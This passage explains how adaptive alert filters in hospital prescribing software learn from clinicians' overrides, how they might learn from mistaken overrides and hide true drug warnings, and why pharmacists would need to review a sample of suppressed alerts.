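Some hospital software already learns from how clinicians respond to alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes filters that suppress alerts based on each prescriber's responses, an approach that has proved feasible in single-site studies. Such a filter could remove many useless interruptions, but it could also learn from mistaken overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss the true ones. Among the Harvard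 clinicians who overrode most, nearly a third of the sampled overrides were inappropriate, and a filter trained on their responses might hide the warnings they should have heeded.

If the filter wrongly hides an alert, nobody can accept or override it, so the mistake won't appear in the override data. The hospital can detect it only if pharmacists regularly review a random sample of the hidden alerts.
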